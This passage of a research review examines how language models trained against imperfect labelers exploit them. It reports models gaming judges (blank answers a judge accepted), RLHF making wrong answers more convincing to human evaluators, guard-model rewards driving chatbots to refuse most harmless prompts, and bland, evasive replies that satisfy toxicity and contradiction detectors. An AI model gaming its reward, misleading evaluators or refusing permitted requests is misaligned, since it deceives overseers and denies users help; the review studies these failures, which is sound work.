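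The effect also appears without a language model. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used a simple search that kept and varied whichever answer templates earned a reward. When a faulty mathematics checker supplied the reward, it ended up accepting 97% of the answers, while a stricter checker accepted 15%. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, it accepted 76%.

### Rules and judge models

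Labelers in ordinary use have defects that nobody planted. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared two common types of labeler in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), and Gupta and Joshi summarize the results. When rule-based checkers accepted a mathematics answer, it was correct at least 99% of the time. But they rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematics answers and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

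Judge models did better than the rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of reward. In up to 78% of cases, simple patterns with no mathematical content fooled judges that write out their reasoning. When the researchers trained a policy against one such judge, the reward kept rising after about step 450 while real accuracy fell. The rule-based checker's false alarms only left the policy somewhat worse than it could have been. A classifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning also remained reliable.

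Someone choosing between the two labelers by their accuracy on existing answers would therefore have picked the wrong one. Accuracy can still be a useful guide, though. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe ten runs that used the same judge and mathematics problems and differed only in their random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give blank answers, which the judge accepted. It was doing this consistently within about 170 steps. A developer who ran only one of the other five would have seen nothing wrong with the judge.

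### Where the errors did not spread

The best evidence against a general drift comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from a widely used collection. Each task comes with about three tests, which miss many bugs. Before this training, 15% of the model's programs that passed those tests failed a newer set of about a hundred tests per task. Zhang rewarded one copy using the original tests and the other using the newer ones, and kept everything else the same. Zhang also chose the main analysis before seeing the results.

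If training had favored the programs that the weak tests wrongly let through, their share of the rewarded programs should have grown. This share, $q$ in the equation that Moya and colleagues derived, was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change well within the noise. It stayed flat in a second family of models and fell in a third. It also didn't grow when training was extended from 400 to 800 steps.

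The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but had almost no effect on what the model learned. On new tasks, scored with the newer tests, the two copies finished 0.2 points apart. Zhang examined all 2,821 disputed programs from the first model family and confirmed bugs in only 48%. Most of the rest failed the newer tests for other reasons, such as faults in those tests.

The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes without teaching new ones. When a correct program and a buggy one both pass, they get the same reward, so the comparison within the group doesn't favor the buggy one. Some blind spots may also apply to more problems than others. If a certain phrase can fool a judge, it will work on any problem, so every success reinforces the same habit. The gaps in a set of tests vary from task to task,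 so a bug that the tests miss on one task usually won't help on the next.

The models were small and the runs short, so the result may not hold for stronger models. With five runs per version, Zhang also couldn't have reliably detected a loss of less than 1.5 points. And there was some pressure toward wrong code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was disputed, so all of the positive reinforcement from those groups went to programs that failed the newer tests.

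Majority-vote training can also be harmless. He et al. found that it stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer, while larger sets led to collapse. When they trained a policy on 32 problems for which nearly all the initial votes were wrong, it became more confident in those wrong answers, but its scores on two separate mathematics competitions improved. He et al. think that a small set changes the policy's answers to those particular problems without shifting its general behavior. The starting model also matters. A small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its label accuracy above 0.8 throughout the run, while the accuracy of a comparable model without that prior training fell almost to zero.

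### How much random error can training tolerate?

Experiments with random errors can look even more reassuring. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed all the rewards on 40% of the questions. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, still reached 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Here $1-a-m$ is only 0.2, but the correct rewards on the other 60% of questions all push the policy toward good reasoning, and the reversed rewards push too weakly to cancel this.

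Reversed rewards did more harm in other setups. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. In programming experiments by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), reversing the rewards of 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3 to 5.

It is also unclear what the Qwen results measure. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21 points on the same problems, while correct rewards raised it by 29. When other researchers gave that model the first 60% of each problem's text, it reproduced the rest for 55% of the problems, compared with 4% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen's training data probably included the problems. A model like this can improve for reasons that have little to do with the labels, so its tolerance for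 bad labels may not carry over to other models. The experiment in which training on wrong answers alone nearly matched GRPO also used this model, so its results on MATH deserve the same caution.

Wrong labels do more harm when they agree with the policy's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy already tended to give these wrong answers, so the faulty references reinforced them regularly. A random wrong answer would rarely earn a reward because the policy would rarely write it.

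### Acceptable outputs among the negatives

Most of this evidence concerns failures that the labeler accepts, but rejecting correct answers also hurts training. Gupta and Joshi report that when Xu, Li and colleagues used a small model to recover correct answers that their rule-based checker had rejected, the trained policy's average score was 54.5%, compared with 51.8% without this step. The gain of 2.7 points is modest, considering that more than a third of the rejected answers in their audit were correct.

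Search engines provide an older and more striking example, because their training negatives can include relevant passages that nobody labeled. In the standard MS MARCO dataset, people marked only about one relevant passage per query, and developers treated everything else as irrelevant. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, manually checked passages that a retrieval model had ranked near the top but nobody had marked as relevant. About 70% of them answered the query or were highly relevant. Training on such passages as negatives without filtering out the relevant ones lowered the model's ranking score from about 33 to 26.

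The share was so high because the researchers took the passages the model ranked highest, and a good model ranks relevant passages highly. A language model's training loop usually samples outputs at random, so the share of false alarms should grow more slowly there. It could grow faster if developers selected the negatives to which the policy assigned the highest probability.

The problem persists in larger datasets. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to find relevant passages mislabeled as negatives in common training collections. Retrieval models improved after the researchers relabeled those passages as relevant.

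### Human labelers

People can also become less reliable judges as a policy learns to satisfy them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on rewards that stood in for human approval. Some evaluators judged answers to questions about a long text and others judged solutions to programming problems, with between 3 and 10 minutes for each.

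Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 points on the programming problems. It rose because the answers defended wrong conclusions more persuasively and the programs had bugs that were harder to find, not because the evaluators had become worse at the job. With more time, they might have caught more of these errors, but developers who collect human labels at scale also have to limit the time spent on each label.

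This result is similar to the one with the 15 language models, except that here the answers came from one model at two stages of training. The labelers' accuracy changed between those stages, but two measurements can't show whether it changed steadily or all at once.

### What nobody has tracked

Hardly any studies track the labeler's errors on the policy's own outputs in every round. Egashira and colleagues did, but with defects they designed themselves. Zhang and Mahmoud and colleagues tracked labelers that people actually use, but mainly to count wrong acceptances. None of these studies reports the share of false alarms among the negatives from round to round, which the false-alarm formula predicts. This figure would be especially useful for toxicity classifiers and contradiction detectors, the labelers with which this kind of training began.

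Cost is one obstacle to measuring the drift. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had to consult three leading models about every criterion of every answer they checked. For open-ended writing, people might have to do the checking instead.

The training records can't replace such checks. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases with the same labeler. In one, every output the labeler accepts is good, and in the other, some are failures. The labeler gives the same verdicts in both cases, so the policy receives the same rewards and changes in the same way. No analysis of the records could tell the cases apart, however detailed the records were.

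Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report a labeler's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. That would be a clear improvement, but it could still miss large changes in between. In one experiment, He and colleagues had a model check its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. The accuracy of its labels dropped until around step 200 and then recovered, while the share of puzzles it really solved kept rising. Measurements at the start and end would have missed the drop, and anyone who stopped at step 200 would have wrongly expected a collapse.

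## When did a safety detector become the goal?

Several studies have compared a safety detector's scores with other evidence after training. This can show whether the detector had become the goal, meaning that training raised its score without making the model safer, or by giving up something useful. It helps to ask whether an independent check confirms the gain, and what the model stopped doing. The second question matters because a model that refused every request would pass any independent safety check. Both questions also apply when developers train against detectors of dishonesty or hidden reasoning.

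### How CRINGE reached 99.9%

Adolphs and colleagues ran their safety experiment on BlenderBot, a 400-million-parameter chatbot that had learned from Reddit conversations. People on Reddit often answer insults with insults, and so did the chatbot. The curated negatives came from three public datasets of unsafe text, including one of toxic Wikipedia comments. After training, the chatbot replied to toxic Wikipedia comments from a test set, and a classifier was used to count the safe replies. The same classifier had labeled the chatbot's own replies for the second round of training.

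As a second check, the researchers ran the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector that was not involved in the training. They also measured how much the chatbot's replies in ordinary conversations overlapped with human replies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Safe, by the training classifier | Safe, by Perspective | Overlap with human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
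| Unlikelihood, curated data | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, curated data | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, curated data plus a self-generated round | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The gain also showed up on a second classifier that wasn't used in training. The second round cut unsafe replies from 5.5% to 0.1% as measured by the training classifier, and from 2.5% to 0.1% as measured by Perspective.

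Both detectors score toxicity, though, and detectors that score the same thing tend to make the same mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial safety judge called Jev on 267 responses that people had labeled harmful. Jev rated 30 of them safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier from another developer, missed 15 of the same 30. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about 3. A second detector can therefore confirm a gain and still miss much of the same harm.

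There is some evidence of how much the classifier used in CRINGE missed. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) built it in *DIRECTOR* to evaluate their own method, a chatbot with a second output layer that steers it away from unsafe tokens as it writes. They called the classifier independent because they trained it separately from the chatbot. But it learned from the same three datasets that later supplied CRINGE's curated negatives, so any gap in those datasets could affect both the model CRINGE trained and the classifier that tested it.

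Arora and colleagues also asked people to judge replies to 150 of the toxic test prompts:

| Chatbot | Safe, by the classifier | Safe, by people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.7% | 36% |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 71% |

The improvement was real, and it was slightly larger when people judged the replies (35 points) than when the classifier did (30 points). But people judged 29% of DIRECTOR's replies unsafe, while the classifier flagged only about 10%. Even if every flag was right, the classifier missed about two-thirds of the unsafe replies, assuming the sample of 150 was typical.

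So a chatbot that scores 99.9% with this classifier could still write many replies that people would call unsafe. Adolphs and colleagues reported no human ratings, so it is unclear how many second-round replies were really safe.

### Safe replies about nothing

The paper's sample replies suggest what the chatbot stopped doing. When a user made pig noises and called the chatbot a pig, the original version said this had made it laugh. The version trained for two rounds said it was sorry the user felt that way and hoped they would feel better soon. It answered another abusive comment with sympathy, then asked whether the user had pets and mentioned its cat. When a user hoped that some people would die, it again offered sympathy and suggested finding a hobby.

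Arora and colleagues noticed that DIRECTOR's replies also drifted toward the generic and off-topic, and thought this might be a good strategy. It is a reasonable way to handle a troll. We can't tell from three published examples how common such replies were. But stock sympathy is an easy way to satisfy a toxicity classifier, because it is inoffensive whatever the user has said. In the invented example of the complaint about a deaf neighbor's alarm clock, "I'm sorry to hear that. Do you have any pets?" would pass the labeler without helping the user.

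Adolphs and colleagues measured the overlap with human replies partly to rule this out, and the overlap rose slightly. But they measured it on friendly small talk, so it shows only that the chatbot still conversed normally when nobody provoked it. They did not measure whether its replies to toxic comments, where its behavior had changed most, were useful.

In another experiment, they didn't use a classifier in the final test. They trained BlenderBot 2, a larger chatbot that can search the internet, on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. Then they compared its replies with human-written ones and measured its perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicts each token of the human replies. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

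| Training | Overlap, familiar topics | Overlap, new topics | Overlap, all evaluation data | Perplexity, all evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 15.3 | 14.9 | 10.0 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 10.8 |

The first round, on human labels, clearly helped. The second left average overlap unchanged but slightly lowered overlap on new topics. After the second round, the model also assigned lower probability to human replies than it had before any of this training. Adolphs and colleagues suggest the model may have overfitted to the training topics.

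A 0.6-point change in word overlap is small, and word overlap is a crude measure of quality. General quality is also harder to classify than toxicity, so the labels may have been worse in this experiment. Still, the second round looks much more impressive when the labeler, or a detector like it, also scores the result.

### When people stopped agreeing with the detector

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues compared a detector with human judgment more thoroughly. They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text from which they had removed documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They also tried two methods that act while the model writes. One generates up to four continuations and returns the one that a separate classifier rates least toxic, and the other steers the model's internal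 state away from toxicity. They didn't use self-generated negatives.

By Perspective's scores, these methods greatly reduced toxic output. On Gehman and colleagues' test, the ordinary model produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the harmless openings. The strictest training filter reduced this to 17%, and adding the output filter reduced it to 1%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version. They also found the detoxified models less toxic on average. Perspective still scored some continuations from the strongly detoxified models as very likely toxic, but the raters considered most of these harmless.

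| | Ordinary model | Strictest training filter |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between Perspective and people, all ratings | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Same, for toxic openings and scores above 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Flagged continuations that contain the word "gay" | 4.1% | 30.2% |

Adding the output filter lowered the overall correlation further, to 0.17, but adding the steering method as well brought it back up to 0.49. With all three methods together, only three of the rated continuations had a very high score, too few to say much about the flags that remained.

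Once real toxicity was rare, harmless text that mentioned certain groups made up a larger share of what Perspective flagged, as the false-alarm formula predicts. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% of them harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. The model hadn't learned to exploit Perspective, because it never trained on its own outputs. The result also compares methods of different strengths, so it doesn't show how the errors would change over successive rounds.

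If developers had used the flagged continuations as negative examples in a further round of training, almost a third of those examples would have contained the word "gay", and the model would have learned to avoid the subject. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the toxicity scores further would make people judge the model less toxic. It might only make the side effects worse.

### The language that models lost

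Those side effects were already considerable. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African American English as probably toxic, compared with 15.4% of tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. Filtering the training text by these scores removed some harmless writing along with the abuse. Models trained on the filtered text were worse at predicting all kinds of text, but the decline was greatest for African American English and for text about women and ethnic minorities.

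Raters found the filtered models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, so someone reading it would hardly have noticed a change. Reading a model's output doesn't reveal which sentences it no longer writes. Finding out requires measuring how well the model handles text on the subjects or in the dialects it may have lost.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one that developed pairwise CRINGE, did this with GPT-2. They used four detoxification methods, including further training on non-toxic text and steering the model while it writes. For the test, they collected harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so that dialect was the main difference. A third set of harmless tweets contained words for minority identities,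 such as "gay" or "Muslim".

The steering method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the white-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on those that mentioned minorities. Some increase was to be expected because the methods were trained on online comments and tested on tweets, but that doesn't explain why it was so uneven. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With one method, perplexity on African American English rose from about 3 times that on white-aligned English to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. A developer would probably notice a problem well before reaching that extreme setting.

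Crowdworkers also found the problem when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 openings in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the opening was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often names the minority it targets. A classifier can therefore lower its training error by treating the dialect or the group's name as a sign of toxicity. All four methods inherited this mistake because they relied on the same kind of labeled data, directly or through a classifier.

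The same bias can distort the evaluation. Welbl and colleagues had their most strictly filtered model continue tweets in both dialects. By Perspective's scores, the model was still more likely to produce something toxic after tweets in African American English (22%, compared with 14% for the other dialect). People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found no clear difference. A developer who relied on the detector would have kept trying to close a gap that probably didn't exist, most likely with more of the same filtering.

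### What happens when a guard model supplies the reward

In chatbots, the more familiar side effect is *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests because they look harmful. In 2023, several models objected to the word "kill" when asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links the problem especially to the release of Llama 2's chat models and notes that it has since become less prominent.

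Some over-refusal can occur even without a detector's mistakes. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) shows that it appears early when a model learns to refuse toxic prompts, even though the training examples are real toxic prompts paired with suitable refusals. The model represents toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound toxic similarly, so learning to refuse the toxic ones makes it more likely to refuse the harmless ones too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also reports that models are more likely to reject harmless queries that are close in meaning to the phrases they have learned to refuse.

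Reinforcement learning can take this much further. Many developers now use *guard models*, language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and a guard's classification can serve as the reward. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team used its guard to train two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot. One version received a reward of 1 when the guard classified its output as safe and 0 otherwise. The other received a score for helpfulness, with a large penalty for unsafe responses and a smaller one for refusals.

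For the test, the team used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. They kept their own guard out of the safety evaluation and used a large Qwen model and WildGuard, another group's guard model, instead. These are the results when the chatbot answered without reasoning first:

| Reward | Safe, by the large Qwen model | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
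| Guard's verdict only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Guard's verdict, helpfulness and a refusal penalty | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

When the guard's verdict was the only reward, the safety gain held up in two separate checks, but the chatbot became almost useless on these prompts. If the refusal rate covers the whole test set, the chatbot must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, because there were too few harmful ones to account for all the refusals. This could have happened even if the guard made no mistakes, because refusals are safe and the reward covered only safety. Even a perfect detector can become the goal if it measures only part of what developers want.

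Tests of general ability would have given little warning. Scores in mathematics, programming and science changed by no more than about a point, and the score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 9.5% to 8.5%. The chatbot had stopped answering the kind of prompt used in its safety training, and these tests contain few such prompts.

The combined reward fixed the refusals, but its results are harder to interpret. It penalized every refusal, even of requests the chatbot should have refused, so the chatbot had to find safe answers to harmful prompts. Of the two judges, WildGuard labeled 1.9% of its responses unsafe, and the large Qwen model labeled 13.5% unsafe. The team reported no human ratings that could show which judge was more accurate.

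A plain refusal rate also can't distinguish good refusals from bad ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses a more informative measure. A judge model that plays no part in training compares each response with a reference answer. It counts needless refusals, stock refusals and safe-looking but unhelpful answers as exploiting the reward, but not correct refusals of risky requests.

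Other developers try to prevent the collapse by adding harmless prompts to the training data. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) scores answers to harmful prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, and scores answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. On harmless prompts, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards a model for reasoning that the request is benign and then answering accordingly. The labeler's view of harm still matters, but refusing everything no longer earns the highest reward.

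### Safety judges and people

These experiments rarely use human judgment, but Lee and colleagues combined it with measurements throughout training. They used GRPO to train two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with Jev as the labeler. Jev estimates the probability that a response is harmful, and on harmful prompts the reward was one minus that probability. On other prompts, the chatbots earned a reward for not refusing. Two other models also scored the responses, but their scores did not affect the reward.

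The researchers counted responses that Jev confidently passed but another model labeled harmful. They tracked these misses both as a share of the remaining harm and as a share of all responses to harmful prompts. According to Qwen3Guard, their main reference, misses fell as a share of all responses in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, including one Llama run where they went from 1.48% to 0.54%. But in most comparisons, misses rose as a share of the remaining harm, because the harm Jev could detect fell faster during training than the harm it missed. Someone who saw only that share would have concluded that the policies were learning to exploit Jev, when they were mostly becoming safer.

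A small change to the reward produced a different result. Missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points in the two runs when Llama's reward was 1 for any response to a harmful prompt that Jev scored below 0.5, and 0 for the rest. One likely reason is that a response just under the threshold earned as much as a perfectly safe one, so the policy got no extra reward for making it safer. Successful attacks on HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark that tries to trick chatbots into harmful answers, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so the benchmark alone would not have shown the rise in missed harm.

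With WildGuard as the labeler, missed harm did not increase as measured by Qwen3Guard. It increased in both runs as measured by the other reference model, though only one of the increases was statistically significant. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. WildGuard's training data may be partly responsible. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that every refusal of a harmful prompt in that dataset is labeled "unharmful", which could teach a guard to treat the wording of a refusal as evidence of safety.

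People then read 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that had used Jev's probability. They judged only 13.3% of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged to be harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models had overstated this kind of missed harm seven- to ninefold. The automatic check also missed some harmful responses. People found 10 among those that Jev had confidently passed, and two much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of them.

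The human labels aren't a firm standard either, because the two readers often disagreed and never agreed that a confidently passed response was harmful. Jev's remaining blind spot seems to be mostly responses that people are unsure about too. On this evidence, most of the safety gain with Jev's probability was real.

What the policies gave up depended on the model. Lee and colleagues tested them on prompts that sound harmful but are safe:

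| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after training, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% | 25.6% and 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.9% | 47.8% and 76.9% |

Llama and Qwen were trained with the same labeler and reward rule, apart from a change in Jev's version that barely affected its verdicts. After training, Llama refused fewer of these safe prompts, but Qwen refused far more, even though the reward favored not refusing. On ordinary instructions, however, a judge model preferred the trained Llama's answers to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time in the two runs. Adding a helpfulness score to the reward raised these rates to 59% and 53%, but in one of those runs the refusal rate on the safe prompts rose to 42.8%. No single measure of what a policy has stopped doing would have shown all of these changes.

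### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI has changed what it rewards. It used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the replacement, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. One model scores how well a response $y$ complies with the safety policy, another scores how helpful it is, and the reward is the product:

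$$r(y) = h(y)\,s(y)$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is zero for a seriously unsafe response, however helpful, and low for a useless refusal, even a safe one. When a full answer would be unsafe, the policy can still get a high reward by explaining why it won't give one and offering a safe alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that also tries to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer options.

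Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, then graded them automatically on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear. On openly malicious requests, safety stayed about the same overall but was slightly worse when users asked for help with illegal activity. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

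The human evaluation doesn't have that problem. For 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity, three to five reviewers compared the two models' responses without knowing which was which. They never saw OpenAI's safety policy, so they judged for themselves what was dangerous.

| Reviewers' judgment | Trained to refuse | Trained on safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Response is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% |

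This study answers both questions better than most earlier studies. The gain held up when people who hadn't seen the rules behind the reward checked it, and much of what the model stopped doing was refusing without offering help. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the reviewers covered only one kind of risk. They also had to judge danger by reading, and a reader without the relevant expertise may not recognize which technical details would help someone cause harm.

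## When did a contradiction detector become the goal?

A chatbot can avoid triggering a toxicity detector by offering bland sympathy, and a contradiction detector by never committing to anything, since only a reply that makes a claim can contradict an earlier one. Detectors of unsupported statements have a similar weakness, because short, obvious or irrelevant statements are easy to support. Training against these detectors has mostly reduced the errors they detect, but it has sometimes also taught models to say less or change the subject.

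### How the detector works

Most contradiction detectors rely on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of judging whether one text, the premise, supports or conflicts with another, the hypothesis. *MaxIM* (2026), which studies summaries that a model updates as new text arrives, uses the three standard labels. A hypothesis is *entailed* if the premise fully supports it, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the premise, and *neutral* if it adds something the premise doesn't support.

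Suppose a chatbot has said, "I'm deaf, and I wake up to a flashing lamp." Here are four things it might say later:

| Later reply | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "A lamp wakes me up." | Entailed |
| "The ringing wakes me every morning." | Contradicted |
| "I get up at six." | Neutral |
| "Good question! Do you have any pets?" | Neutral |

A contradiction detector for conversation has to pass neutral replies, because people constantly say new things. It therefore passes the question about pets, whatever the user asked. Summaries have to meet a stricter standard, because they shouldn't add anything to their source. The question about pets would fail that standard, but a summary that says almost nothing could pass.

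Two well-known shortcuts also lead NLI classifiers to make mistakes. People who write contradictions for training data often add a "not", so a classifier can learn to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. It might then flag "I can't hear an alarm clock", which is consistent with being deaf. A classifier can also learn that a hypothesis sharing most of its words with the premise is probably entailed, so it can miss a contradiction that changes only a number.

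### Contradictions from a fixed set

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) used a fixed set of negative examples and no detector. Its data came from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from conversations between people playing assigned characters. Crowdworkers had tagged the sentences with simple facts about the speaker, and the NLI labels followed from comparing those facts. About 110,000 contradictory pairs were negatives, and about 310,000 entailed or neutral pairs were positive examples. Given the first sentence of a pair, the model learned to imitate the second if it was consistent. If it was contradictory, the unlikelihood loss lowered the probability of each of its tokens.

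The researchers then measured the model's perplexity on the second sentence of new pairs (higher perplexity means the model finds the sentence less likely). They also checked how often it favored a consistent sentence over a contradictory one.

| Second sentence | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Favored over a contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
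| Entailed, matched only by its tagged facts | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

Before this training, the model assigned contradictions a much higher probability than neutral sentences. Li and colleagues think this is because contradictions share many words with the premise and the model couldn't judge whether they made sense. In one example, a speaker mentions working in real estate for 12 years. The model's perplexity was 3.1 for a near copy that said fifteen years and 3.9 for a correct paraphrase. After training, it was 17.6 for the near copy and 3.8 for the paraphrase.

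Another example suggests that the model learned more than to avoid certain sentences. Its perplexity for "I love running" was 227 after the speaker said they did not like running, but 3 after the speaker said they liked it.

The effect was smaller when the model was given a whole conversation. Perplexity on contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model ranked neutral sentences as more likely than contradictory ones 70% of the time, up from 37%. In both settings, perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only slightly, from 11.4 to no more than 11.9. Neutral sentences in this dataset also make claims, and they stayed about as likely as before, so there is no sign that the model learned to avoid claims in general.

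But these tests only measure how the model scores sentences that someone else wrote. Li and colleagues had people evaluate their methods for reducing repetition and overused words, but not their method for reducing contradictions. It is therefore unclear whether the model contradicted itself less in its own replies.

### Adding a self-generated round

Adolphs and colleagues did test what the model wrote. They trained BlenderBot on DECODE, Nie and colleagues' dataset of human-written contradictions, and then added a round of the chatbot's own labeled replies. A classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies to DECODE conversations were free of contradictions.

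| Training | Judged coherent | Overlap with human replies in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood, curated data | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| CRINGE, curated data | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, curated data plus a self-generated round | 96.5% | 18.4 |

The curated negatives reduced contradictory replies from 20.7% to 4.7%. The self-generated round removed about a quarter of those that remained, bringing the rate to 3.5%. In the safety experiment, the same step had removed nearly all the remaining failures that the classifier could detect.

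Overlap with human replies held steady on the test data, but on the validation data, which developers use to choose settings, gaining coherence meant losing some overlap. Adolphs and colleagues suggest controlling this trade-off by adjusting the weight of the negative loss or the number of rounds. The overlap test is also an easy one, because the chatbot was trained on the same kind of small talk.

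They don't name the classifier that labeled the chatbot's replies in this experiment. In the safety experiment, the same classifier labeled the replies and graded the result. Their general recipe is to train the labeler on the curated data, and the grader here was a classifier that Arora and colleagues had trained on DECODE. So even if the labeler and the grader were different models, they had probably learned from the same contradictions.

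For safety, the researchers had used Perspective as an independent check, but for contradictions they reported neither a second detector nor human ratings. Arora and colleagues had tested their classifier on DECODE itself and found its accuracy in line with earlier work. The conversations with bots that Nie and colleagues collected would have been a closer test.

The CRINGE paper includes three sample conversations. In the first, the chatbot's character can't wait to gamble in Las Vegas, and the other person hopes it won't come home broke. The original chatbot replied that it doesn't really gamble much. After training with CRINGE, it said, "That's a good way to look at it!" and asked what the other person does in their free time. In the second, the character is in jail for stealing gum, and someone asks what it did last time. After both rounds of training, the chatbot said that it stole and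 got in trouble, then asked, "What about you?" In the third, it agreed with a remark about traffic and asked what the other person does for work.

These replies contradict nothing, but they add little. Arora and colleagues printed similar replies from DIRECTOR, which answered a remark about an old iPhone by asking about hobbies besides Instagram. Still, the original BlenderBot also asked a stock question in one of the three conversations. The researchers required replies of at least 20 tokens, which encourages filler. The samples can't show whether training made evasion more common, and neither can the coherence score, because it counts an evasive reply as a success.

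### Staying in character

More recent work uses reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge of consistency. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play patients, students and conversation partners, so that developers could use it to train and test other chatbots. Untrained models play these roles badly; a simulated patient with depression, for example, may become cheerful after a few turns.

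A larger Llama model judged whether each line fit the assigned character, and the share of lines that fit was the main measure of success. Training raised it by 58.5% for conversation partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, relative to the starting scores. The judge agreed with human verdicts 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the role, while people agreed with one another only 71% to 75% of the time. Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings of ten dialogues from the trained models supported the improvement.

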